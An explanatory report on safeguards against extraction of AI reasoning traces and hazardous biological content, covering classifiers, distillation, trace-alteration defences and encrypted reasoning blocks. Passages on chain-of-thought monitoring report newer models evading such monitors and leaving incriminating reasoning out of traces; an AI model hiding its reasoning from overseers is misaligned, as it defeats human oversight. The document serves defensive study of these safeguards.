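# Safeguards against the extraction of reasoning traces and hazardous biological content from deployed AI models

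## What is protected, and from whom

A large language model generates text piece by piece, and a reasoning model is one that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Most large commercial providers withhold the trace from users, and a withheld trace is called protected reasoning. The same providers also block biological content that could help someone cause serious harm, such as methods for making a dangerous pathogen. They use many of the same safeguards for both, including account checks, automated filters, training that makes the model decline, and investigation of suspicious use. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the post *Combatting adversarial distillation* that it had brought its protections for reasoning closer to the ones it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

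### From question to answer

A language model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, so working written before an answer can change that answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in its Claude models, the model uses this working to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. In one example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In its working, it divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21, which divides 147 exactly. Its answer then gives 21 and sets out the method more neatly.

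Even in that example, the reader does not see the trace. Anthropic returns a summary that a different model writes from the full reasoning text, and no setting returns the original. Its newer models return no reasoning text by default. Customers still pay for the whole trace, so the billed length does not match the length of the text they see.

An explanation that a user requests afterwards differs from both because the model generates new text about an answer it has already given. Where earlier traces stay in the conversation, as they do on recent Claude models, the model can draw on the trace without reproducing it. Anthropic allows such explanations. In *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers whose requests its filters have declined, it suggests asking for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the actions the model took.

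A reasoning trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that a trace can be misleading or even fabricated, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. Stronger models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The trace is still useful to someone who wants to copy a model, because steps that lead to correct answers are good training material whether or not they match the model's actual computation.

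### Where the two overlap

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate research and the making of weapons. A model that helps a laboratory study a pathogen could help someone else develop a harmful one. Providers therefore try to block only content that would give real help to someone trying to cause harm. Anthropic gives "dangerous lab methods" as an example in its description of its biological category.

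Hazardous material can appear in a reasoning trace even when the final answer leaves it out. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) tested 15 reasoning models, each on about 41,000 prompts from public collections of harmful requests and attacks on models. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also scored every trace and answer, including their own, from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. The paper defines a "leak" as a case where the trace scores 4 or more on at least one principle and the answer scores below 4 on all of them. In one leak, the prompt asked about poisoning someone, and the model discussed poisons and doses in its trace before refusing.

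Average severity was higher in the traces than in the answers for all 15 models, but the differences were tiny, at most 0.0278 on the five-point scale. Li and colleagues attribute the small differences to the many low-severity cases and describe serious failures as rare but high in impact. Their evidence on biology is also indirect, since the twenty principles include physical harm and dual-use research but no category for biological weapons. For the Claude models, they presumably scored summaries of the reasoning, because Anthropic returns nothing else.

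Detecting such content is harder in a trace than in a prompt or final answer. The usual tool is a safety classifier, an automated check that flags or blocks a model's inputs or outputs independently of the model's own judgement. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available classifiers on prompts, traces and final answers in English and Chinese. Fourteen did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of unsafe text it catches. The best classifier on traces scored 84.26% there and 88.27% on prompts, but another, WildGuard, fell from 86.37% on prompts to 59.63% on traces. Commercial providers use their own classifiers, which may do better. Still, the result gives providers a reason to withhold traces as well as filter them, because users then do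 not receive any unsafe content in a trace that the classifier misses.

The overlap also arises from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train another. Much of this is ordinary business. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers distil their own large models into smaller ones and that OpenAI, among others, sells distillation tools to its customers. Distillation is adversarial when the provider of the copied model has not authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, objects on safety grounds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without necessarily acquiring its safety measures. The copy may then answer a biology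 question that the original would refuse or that a classifier would block.

OpenAI has tested how much the trace adds to this for cybersecurity. It trained one copy of a pretrained student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning traces and another copy on what users normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and the record of tool use). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that after the first stage of training, the version trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After a further stage, it stayed ahead only at the highest computing budget tested and fell behind at lower ones, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The trace seems to help a copier, but not under all conditions, and because this was a company's internal study of hacking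 skills, any conclusion about biology is an inference.

Providers also have a commercial interest in preventing copying, and not everyone accepts their framing. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as an industry-standard technique and its use through commercial interfaces as a long-standing grey area. Its examples include Nvidia's Nemotron models and the author's own work on the Olmo models. This is a good reason not to treat every copier as a thief. It is a weaker answer to the safety argument, which depends on whether the copy's owner adds safeguards and would also apply to an authorised copy whose owner was careless about them.

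### Who meets the safeguards

A provider's usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, sets out what people may do with its models. Most people who encounter enforcement of this policy are not aware of having broken any rule. A user may ask a chatbot to show all of its reasoning, or ask how a virus spreads between hosts, only out of curiosity. If the chatbot declines to show its reasoning, such a user loses little, because a summary or short explanation is usually enough.

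Developers can be affected more, because many applications wrap each question in a template, and some templates tell the model to fill in a reasoning section before it answers. This was once a common way to get better results from models that did no reasoning of their own. Anthropic says such prompts are the usual cause of refusals in its "reasoning extraction" category, which covers any attempt to make a model or its interface reveal protected reasoning. The instruction may be in a tool description that someone else wrote. Anthropic recommends no alternative model for these requests, so the remedy is to change the template.

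Safety researchers try to get past the safeguards so they can report what they find. Until they file a report, the provider sees traffic that looks much like an attack. The Indian Express describes a paper from researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the research organisation MATS and the security company Snyk, who found a weakness in how model providers handled encrypted reasoning. They alerted the companies, which changed their interfaces to limit the problem. The researchers also warned that recovered reasoning could expose passwords and access keys, so protecting the trace also protects customers.

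A company copying a model needs a large number of its answers. Toner cites one provider's count of more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts, which the provider judged to be attempts at distillation. Each question may be harmless, such as a mathematics problem or a coding task, and the breach is in how the company uses the answers. Frontier Model Forum concedes that every collection method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. Resemblance between two models is not proof of copying either. The researchers in the Indian Express account found that one open model's outputs closely resembled the hidden reasoning of commercial models on certain prompts, but said their work could not establish distillation.

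Someone seeking a biological weapon wants the content itself, and a single good answer might be enough, so counting requests does little to stop them. They may try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do what its training or its provider forbids, or look for a copied model without safeguards. A provider can miss one attempt to extract reasoning traces and still catch the campaign later, but it has to block hazardous biological detail before the answer reaches the user.

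### One question through the layers

A biology student might ask why people need a new influenza vaccine every year. A well-tuned system should let this harmless question through without the student noticing any of the checks. The sequence here combines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and may not exactly match either company's system.

The provider checks the account first, and may already know whether it looks fraudulent or has a record of misuse. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its signup controls after one extraction campaign. Account history can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A research institute might have verified access,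 which reduces restrictions for organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The student has an ordinary account with no flags.

An input classifier then checks the question and has to distinguish a question about vaccines from a request for help with a pathogen, though both may mention influenza and mutation. A legitimate request that it flags or blocks is a false positive. Wu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of safe items that a classifier marks as unsafe. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless questions would produce 10,000 mistaken flags. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biological category. A customer's software can often respond with a fallback, which reruns the blocked request on another, usually less capable, model.

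The student's question passes, and the model generates its reasoning trace. In it, the model might note that the virus's surface proteins change from season to season and that protection fades with time, and decide how much detail a student needs. The model then writes the answer, since the question gives it no reason to refuse. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a separate safeguard, which OpenAI lists alongside classifiers and later detection.

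An output classifier checks the answer as it appears on the screen. Anthropic can stop a response partway through, and it tells developers to discard the incomplete text. A mistaken stop would be a nuisance during a short answer about vaccines, but it could waste hours of work during a long automated task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but when customers' software calls the model through the API, the task stops.

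If the student is using an application built on Claude, Anthropic's server sends the application the answer and an encrypted block containing the protected reasoning. The student may see a summary of the reasoning or none of it. When the student asks a follow-up question, the application can return the block unchanged, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. If Anthropic has redacted part of the reasoning for safety, the server also sends that part in encrypted form, with no readable text.

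Providers review exchanges afterward for patterns that a single request would not reveal, such as many accounts sending near-identical prompts. One question about vaccines gives them no reason to investigate. Review also covers complaints about mistakes. If a developer's application asks for an explanation and is still refused after the request is reworded, the developer can send the request ID to Anthropic's support staff.

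## Deciding how much of the reasoning users may see

A provider decides in advance how much of a model's reasoning users may see. It can return the full trace, a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer. It can also withhold the trace from the public but give it to particular customers or researchers under an agreement.

### What providers have shown

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning trace and showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary instead. In its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI listed competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the trace among its reasons. It soon emailed warnings to some users who tried to extract the hidden text.

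DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead displayed long and apparently raw traces in the chat interface of R1, released in January 2025. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared providers that March and found that OpenAI's chat interface had begun to show more reasoning after R1 came out, though often in a form that read like a summary. Developers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models still received no reasoning, but paid the same rate for it as for the answer. DeepSeek also charged the same rate for both, but gave developers the reasoning text.

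Anthropic at first showed users Claude's full reasoning, then began to restrict it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for Amazon cloud customers who use Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed return summaries. Models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return the summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines, which helps developers refine their prompts. Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless developers ask for the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner.

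OpenAI still shows users summaries in place of its models' reasoning traces. Google also hides its models' traces, and has offered developers summaries since May 2025. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models researchers tested for leaks of hidden reasoning. DeepSeek cannot withhold R1's traces. It published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who runs R1 on their own computers can read everything it writes.

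Developers have less often offered fuller access by agreement. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it invited customers who needed raw traces for advanced prompt writing to ask its sales team about a developer mode.

### Reasons for hiding and for showing

The most obvious reason to hide traces is competition, because a model can learn a great deal from a few good ones. Chen and colleagues cite s1-32B, whose developers trained an existing model on only 1,000 questions with curated traces and controlled how long it reasoned. It beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Chen and colleagues count this in favour of showing traces, because models small enough to run on a phone gain less from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than from learning from a large model's reasoning. But the company that paid for the large model has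 an interest in hiding its traces.

Its customers may not share that interest. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, took OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage to mean that it did not want other companies to train on its work. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), he objected that he depends on transparency when building software on these models, and that hiding key details of how a model handled his prompt was a step backwards.

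Customers also pay for text they cannot read. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) argues, partly for this reason, that providers should not guard traces as closely as model weights. A customer who sees only a summary has to trust the provider's count of how much the model wrote. An independent audit of those counts would address the billing complaint without releasing any text, but it would not help Willison, who needs the text itself.

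The safety argument for hiding reasoning traces concerns what a model trained on them could do. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the copying of reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies as evidence that distilled models often lose the safety training of the models they learned from. This argument would apply even to a provider with no competitors. Its strength depends on whether the traces teach dangerous skills that the answers and summaries do not.

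Hiding the trace also removes one way for outsiders to check the model's judgement. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a hiring tool whose reasoning reveals that it favours one group of applicants, and a medical system whose reasoning a doctor can follow from symptom to diagnosis. A summary is less useful for these checks because the provider's software selects what it includes.

Full traces can also mislead people. Chen and colleagues warn that users without the relevant expertise may trust a wrong diagnosis more because the steps look careful. Some traces switch between languages, and others plan at length without making progress. These are good reasons for a provider to take care over what it shows the public, but weaker reasons to refuse a trace to a specialist who wants to audit the model.

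OpenAI argues that withholding reasoning traces from users keeps the traces useful for monitoring. A provider can search traces for signs that a model is deceiving someone or sabotaging a task, but this works only if the model writes its reasoning candidly. If users could read the traces, the provider would be under pressure to train the model to keep them polite and within company policy, as it does with answers. The model might then learn to leave incriminating reasoning out of the trace while still acting on it.

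Showing users a summary also removes most of that pressure, since a separate model can tidy the text. In Anthropic's system, the reasoning model never receives the summary. The monitoring argument is therefore a reason to withhold the raw text, but not a strong reason to withhold a summary.

Newer models have also weakened the argument. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. OpenAI found the model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors observing both the trace and the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. If he is right, showing raw traces would also do less harm, because the traces would already be less candid.

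Customers want to monitor their models too. Many now run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. O'Shei writes that the trace, though not always reliable, often shows the first sign that an agent is going astray. Without it, he argues, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and a company may have to deal with a destructive action it could have stopped.

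Anthropic offers a partial substitute for showing users the reasoning. Some of its models write short progress updates between tool calls, and a beta setting returns these as readable text while the reasoning stays hidden. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a piece of code never refreshes an expired token and that it is editing the file to fix this. Such an update shows a developer where the agent is heading, but finding a mistaken assumption may still require the reasoning that came before it.

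### OpenAI's student-model study

OpenAI compared two student models to test the safety argument directly. Their teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity, because OpenAI wanted to know whether a copy could learn offensive skills from harmless material. The baseline student learned only from what users normally see, so any lead for the student with exact traces should reflect what those traces add to what a copier can already collect.

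The students first learned to imitate the teacher's examples through supervised fine-tuning, then underwent reinforcement learning. OpenAI then compared the students on cybersecurity tests at different inference budgets, or limits on the computing a model may use to answer.

Press accounts agree that exact traces generally helped after the first stage, but they differ on the second. OKDIARIO alone reports that the advantage then remained only at the largest budget and reversed at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable says it persisted at "higher inference budgets", while O’Shei reports that the student with exact traces did better after both stages and does not mention budgets. If OKDIARIO is right, a copier who goes on to use reinforcement learning often gains nothing from exact traces. OKDIARIO adds that OpenAI still took the results to suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer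 of cyberattack skills.

That conclusion is reasonable if "limit" is taken in a weak sense. Exact traces help a copier who stops at imitation, and they also help one who can pay for the finished copy to compute for a long time. A determined attacker might well spend heavily on computing, so the small lead at the largest budget tested could matter more than its size suggests. A test at a still larger budget could show the lead growing or disappearing.

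The baseline student had the summaries, so the comparison does not show how much the summaries themselves give away. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that it may be a lot. They found that material easily available from current commercial interfaces could improve a copy's reasoning as much as full hidden traces could, after the copy had further reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if the reasoning can still be approximately reconstructed, and they recommend work on defences that operate across batches of requests.

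Their finding fits OpenAI's results at smaller budgets but is harder to reconcile with its result at the largest budget. The two teams also measured different abilities, since OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills and Javaheri and colleagues were concerned with reasoning in general.

If both are roughly right, replacing a full trace with a summary makes copying somewhat harder but does not prevent it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the copy, and that governments might need broader tools. On this evidence, the provider's safety gain from hiding the trace is uncertain and probably small, while developers lose debugging information immediately.

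### Access by tier

Much of the demand for full traces comes from researchers and companies that build on the models, so a provider could show full traces only to them. Chen and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2025, with separate terms for academics, businesses and the general public.

Universities and other non-commercial researchers would receive raw traces and measures of the model's confidence in its answers. In return, they would undergo ethics reviews for sensitive fields, remove personal information and agree not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Businesses would buy licences, at prices that rise with the risk of the application, the number of queries and the size of the company. They would also accept outside audits, rate limits and watermarks for tracing leaks. A business that broke the terms could lose access permanently and pay a fine of up to 200% of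 its licence fees.

Everyone else would get a concise step-by-step account of the reasoning, with a prominent warning that the model may be wrong. Users could switch between a simple version and a more detailed one. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the EU AI Office would oversee the arrangement.

This would change little for ordinary users, since the public version resembles the summaries providers already offer. Outside researchers would gain the most, because they could examine the reasoning itself instead of the provider's account of it.

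The academic terms also carry a risk. Chen and colleagues want researchers to use the traces to build small models, among other things, and these models could have some of the original model's abilities but be outside the provider's control. Their ban on redistribution covers the traces but may not cover models trained on them.

Contracts and fines can deter an organisation that signs under its own name. Someone copying reasoning traces through thousands of false accounts would ignore both, but would receive only the public version of the traces. The greater danger is that someone steals or misuses a genuine research or business account. A watermark might identify the source of such a leak, but only after the traces had been taken.

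### Altering the trace

A provider could instead show everyone traces that look complete but are poor training material, an approach researchers call antidistillation. Hartman and colleagues describe it as a game in which the provider chooses the altered traces and the copier then chooses the training method that works best on them. The provider wants even the best-trained student model to make as many errors as possible, while keeping the traces close enough to normal that the changes go unnoticed.

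Earlier methods neglected that last condition. One of them, Antidistillation Sampling (ADS), makes the teacher model favour tokens that a stand-in student model learns badly from. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of an average ADS trace had no meaningful content. Honest readers can do little with such traces, which copiers can filter out.

The paper's own method, TARS, lets the model finish and then deletes sentences from the reasoning trace. It builds on research into "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace and on the answer. To find them, TARS examines the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each piece of text draws on earlier pieces. It picks out the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and scores each sentence by the attention it receives from those heads.

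TARS also sorts the sentences by their role in the argument. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, followed by statements of plans, the model's checks of its own work, and finally any other steps. Within each group, it deletes the highest-scoring sentences first. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer.

The method makes sense only if students pick up their teachers' anchors, so Hartman and colleagues checked this first. They had a teacher and a student each rank the sentences in 128 of the teacher's traces on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 before the student trained on the teacher's traces and at 0.78 afterwards. The correlation rose, as they expected, but most of the agreement was there before training, so the anchors may partly be sentences that any language model would attend to.

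In the main experiments, students became less accurate as TARS removed more sentences from the traces they learned from. Hartman and colleagues also compared TARS with removing random sentences, and they attributed the effect to the anchors. The models were small, with teachers of 7 and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and students of 1 to 3 billion, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

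They also had another language model rate the altered traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. The table gives these ratings (higher is better) and the 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Traces | MATH accuracy | MATH rating | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
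| ADS, weakest setting | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
| ADS, strongest setting | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences removed | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
| TARS, up to 10 removed | 54.7% | 4.05 | 88.9% | 3.12 |
| TARS, up to 30 removed | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

TARS leaves accuracy unchanged because it starts deleting text only after the model has produced its answer. ADS interferes with the reasoning as the model writes it, and on GSM8K even its weakest setting cut accuracy by more than half. This gives TARS an advantage, since customers would not accept a defence that made the answers wrong.

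The traces themselves do worse. Removing five sentences barely lowers the ratings, but with 30 removed, the MATH traces score below those from the strongest ADS setting. On GSM8K, the rating falls almost to 1, probably because the solutions are too short to lose many sentences.

Heavy deletion is also easy to detect using perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Removing up to 30 sentences raised perplexity to 2.75 times its normal level on MATH and 6.78 times on GSM8K, whereas ADS never raised it by more than 7%. On MATH, TARS traces were generally closer than ADS traces to the originals in wording and meaning, but on GSM8K the heaviest deletions made them less similar. A provider using TARS has to choose between traces that look normal and traces that do more to hinder a copier. Hartman and colleagues' mathematical analysis points to the same trade-off.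 It assumes that each piece of text depends on a fixed number of preceding pieces, and the resulting limit on detectability rises in proportion to the number of deletions.

Hartman and colleagues report that two simple countermeasures clearly improved students' results under ADS but largely failed against TARS. Reinforcement learning after distillation is a harder test, and Javaheri and colleagues found that it defeats some defences that look effective straight after distillation.

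This protection would make traces less useful to honest readers. TARS first removes remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then the plans and the checks, which a developer would look for when investigating why an agent failed. The remaining trace makes the model look more certain and more direct than it was. Summaries lose information too, and Hartman and colleagues note that they can introduce false statements or obscure important steps, but readers at least know they are reading a summary. An altered trace protects the provider best when nobody can tell that it has been altered, so the provider could not warn its customers without also warning the people copying its model.

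## Securing reasoning that passes through customers' software

A reasoning trace can leave the provider's servers even when it is withheld from users. Models keep no memory between requests, so a customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. For the model to build on its earlier reasoning, it must receive that reasoning again too. The provider can store the reasoning between requests or, as with the student's vaccine question, send it to the customer in an encrypted reasoning block, which Anthropic calls a thinking block and OpenAI calls a reasoning item.

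Models need their earlier reasoning most when they use tools. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant built on Claude why two ledgers differ by £90. The model reasons that a difference divisible by nine often means someone has swapped two digits, and it asks the bookkeeper's software to fetch the March invoices. When they arrive, the model continues the same response, but without its earlier reasoning it would have no record of what it was looking for. Anthropic therefore requires customers to return the block during tool use, and recommends returning every block on later turns too. OpenAI's specification, reproduced in the developer forum post *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, gives a similar instruction to customers who manage the conversation themselves.

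### Storing the trace or handing it over

OpenAI uses both designs. It can return encrypted reasoning to customers who turn off storage of their responses or are in its zero-data-retention programme. Customers whose responses it stored could not get the encrypted copy in July 2025, according to a complaint on its forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. The developer who posted the complaint could no longer switch projects partway through a conversation or resume one after 30 days.

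Anthropic has mainly given the reasoning blocks to customers. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list an alternative called message threads, which entered beta on 2 November. The server stores the conversation, and the customer sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

Giving customers the blocks should improve privacy, because the provider does not need to keep a copy for the conversation to continue. The benefit depends on the provider's other rules, however. With Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic gives customers encrypted blocks but also requires 30 days of data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that customers need express authorisation to use the model under older no-retention agreements.

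Storing the conversation on the server saves the customer from keeping and resending a growing file. That file can get large, and in October Anthropic raised the maximum request size for its own service from 32 to 128 megabytes. Message threads make requests smaller and answers start sooner, but Anthropic does not promise a lower price. The model still has to process its earlier reasoning, and on most recent Claude models customers pay for that reasoning as input on every later turn.

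The designs differ most in how exposed the reasoning is. To obtain a trace stored by the provider, an outsider would have to break into the provider's systems or a customer's account. Encrypted blocks end up in customers' databases, error logs and shared transcripts, where the provider cannot find or delete them. Their safety then depends on how the provider's server responds when someone sends one back.

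### What encryption and signatures leave open

Encryption makes the reasoning unreadable to anyone without the key, which the provider keeps. A cryptographic signature lets the provider confirm that it produced a block of reasoning and that nobody has altered it. Claude's interface combines these functions in one field, "signature", which holds the encrypted reasoning and lets the server verify that Claude generated the block. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same arrangement for Claude on Amazon's cloud.

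These protections work well against tampering. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that a request fails if the customer's software sends back a signature that is cut short, changed or empty. Adding text to the visible part of a hidden block has no effect, because the server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy.

However, the server can decrypt an exact copy of a genuine block and verify its signature no matter who sends it. Encryption and a signature therefore do not restrict which customer can use a block, which model can read it or which conversation it can be used in. The provider has to set those rules separately and check them each time a block comes back.

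In 2026, researchers and providers found that people could reuse reasoning blocks outside their original setting, though OpenAI said nobody had broken the encryption. The remedy is to bind each block to its setting, so that the server refuses or ignores it elsewhere. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how this binding works.

### Binding a block to its setting

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use the reasoning inside. If Anthropic bans an account for copying its models, the people behind it cannot continue the same transcripts from a new account. The rule also protects customers who accidentally publish a conversation.

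Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. When it launched Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that only the model that wrote a block, or a newer one, could read it. In later releases, the limit depends more on capability than on age. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5.1 but cannot read its blocks, while Fable 5.2 can read blocks from both. Anthropic says it restricts the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

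As a side effect of this ordering, customers lose the reasoning when they plan a job on Fable 5.2 and hand the routine work to Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token (a word fragment that providers count for billing). Customers who start on Opus 5.5 and move up to Fable 5.2 keep their reasoning.

The history rule affects developers most. A block stays valid only while everything before it is unchanged, including the messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic says the check prevents someone from replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. Each block also records the one before it, so a customer can delete the oldest blocks, but deleting one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

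Many legitimate programs routinely change earlier parts of a conversation. Some update the current time in the system prompt with every request, and others add a reminder for the model and remove it on the next turn. Many also use compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising the older messages and keeping the recent ones word for word. Anthropic thinks compaction on the customer's side is probably the most common reason developers will need to change their software.

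Developers can replace most of these habits. They can add new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of editing the old ones, and let Anthropic's server do the compaction, which does not count as an edit. They can also summarise the entire conversation into one message and start again without any old blocks. Anthropic says this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work. Some mistakes are harder to spot. If a link in an earlier message now leads to a different picture, the server treats the change as an edit, but a new link to the same picture causes no problem.

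Anthropic introduced the rules gradually. It started the history check with accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation abuse among new accounts. It added account binding with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the first models for which both rules apply to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2 and is for organisations that Anthropic has verified.

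| Model | Accounts subject to the history check | Are blocks limited to linked accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Opened on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opened on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Opened on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Opened on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |

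Applying the history check to new accounts first spared established customers a sudden failure but left the check incomplete for about ten weeks. Anthropic claims only that the check makes copying campaigns harder, and it also uses classifiers that catch requests for the reasoning. It has not published figures on how many campaigns the bindings have stopped or how many legitimate requests have failed because of them.

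### One conversation, four outcomes

To see how these rules work in practice, suppose the bookkeeper's assistant runs on Fable 5.2 and has found the error, a £450 invoice entered as £540. It used 10,000 tokens of reasoning to find it, much of it to rule out other invoices. The bookkeeper now asks whether the ledger contains more mistakes of this kind.

OpenAI has said much less about how GPT-6.2 would treat such a conversation. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 added "persisted reasoning" in July, which presumably means reasoning that carries over between turns. Its entries from then until mid-November do not mention GPT-6.2 or any rule on binding. However, OpenAI changed its interface after researchers reported the reuse problem, so GPT-6.2 may well apply rules that the changelog leaves out.

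If the customer's software returns everything unchanged, Fable 5.2 keeps its reasoning, including which invoices it has already ruled out. This doesn't slow the work, and the customer pays only for the model to reread the reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading 10,000 tokens costs 8 cents, or 0.2 cents if they are still in the server's cache, which temporarily stores recently processed text. GPT-6.2 probably keeps its reasoning too, since OpenAI provides encrypted reasoning for use in later turns.

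If the software edits an earlier message, for example by correcting a date in the bookkeeper's first message, Fable 5.2 rejects the request with an error, and resending it unchanged produces the same error. The developer can restore the original message or choose a setting that drops the affected reasoning. With that setting, the server removes the first invalid reasoning block and every reasoning block after it, without charging for them, and the model answers from the remaining messages and tool results.

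The model may then have to work through the invoices again. Writing 10,000 new tokens costs 40 cents, 200 times the price of reading the old ones from the cache. The edit also makes the cached copy of everything after it useless, so if 100,000 tokens follow the edit, reading them costs 80 cents instead of 2. For these reasons, Anthropic recommends the setting only as a stopgap and advises developers to keep the error if a mismatch could only mean a bug in their code. OpenAI does not say in its changelog whether GPT-6.2 keeps reasoning after an edit, drops it or rejects the request.

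If the customer switches to an older model, such as Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, the server drops Fable 5.2's reasoning but the request still succeeds. The customer does not pay for the dropped blocks, though the first answer after the switch is likely to be slower and more expensive. The software should keep sending the blocks, because Fable 5.2 can read them again if the conversation returns to it. The changelog again gives no rule for GPT-6.2.

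A conversation can switch models without the customer choosing it. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's automatic fallback can rerun it on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, neither of which can read Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks. Anthropic gives customers a credit so that they do not pay twice to cache the conversation, but for about an hour after the switch it may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. A biologist whose legitimate question triggers the classifier can therefore lose both the stronger model and its earlier reasoning.

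If a conversation is copied to an unlinked account and continued there, Fable 5.2 drops the earlier reasoning without an error. This might happen when a freelance bookkeeper finishes a contract and passes the conversation to the client, who continues it from a separate account. The client still has all the readable messages, but the next answer may take longer and use more tokens, an effect Anthropic compares to compaction. The client's software can request a list of dropped blocks. Without it, the client may not realise why the assistant has started checking the same invoices again.

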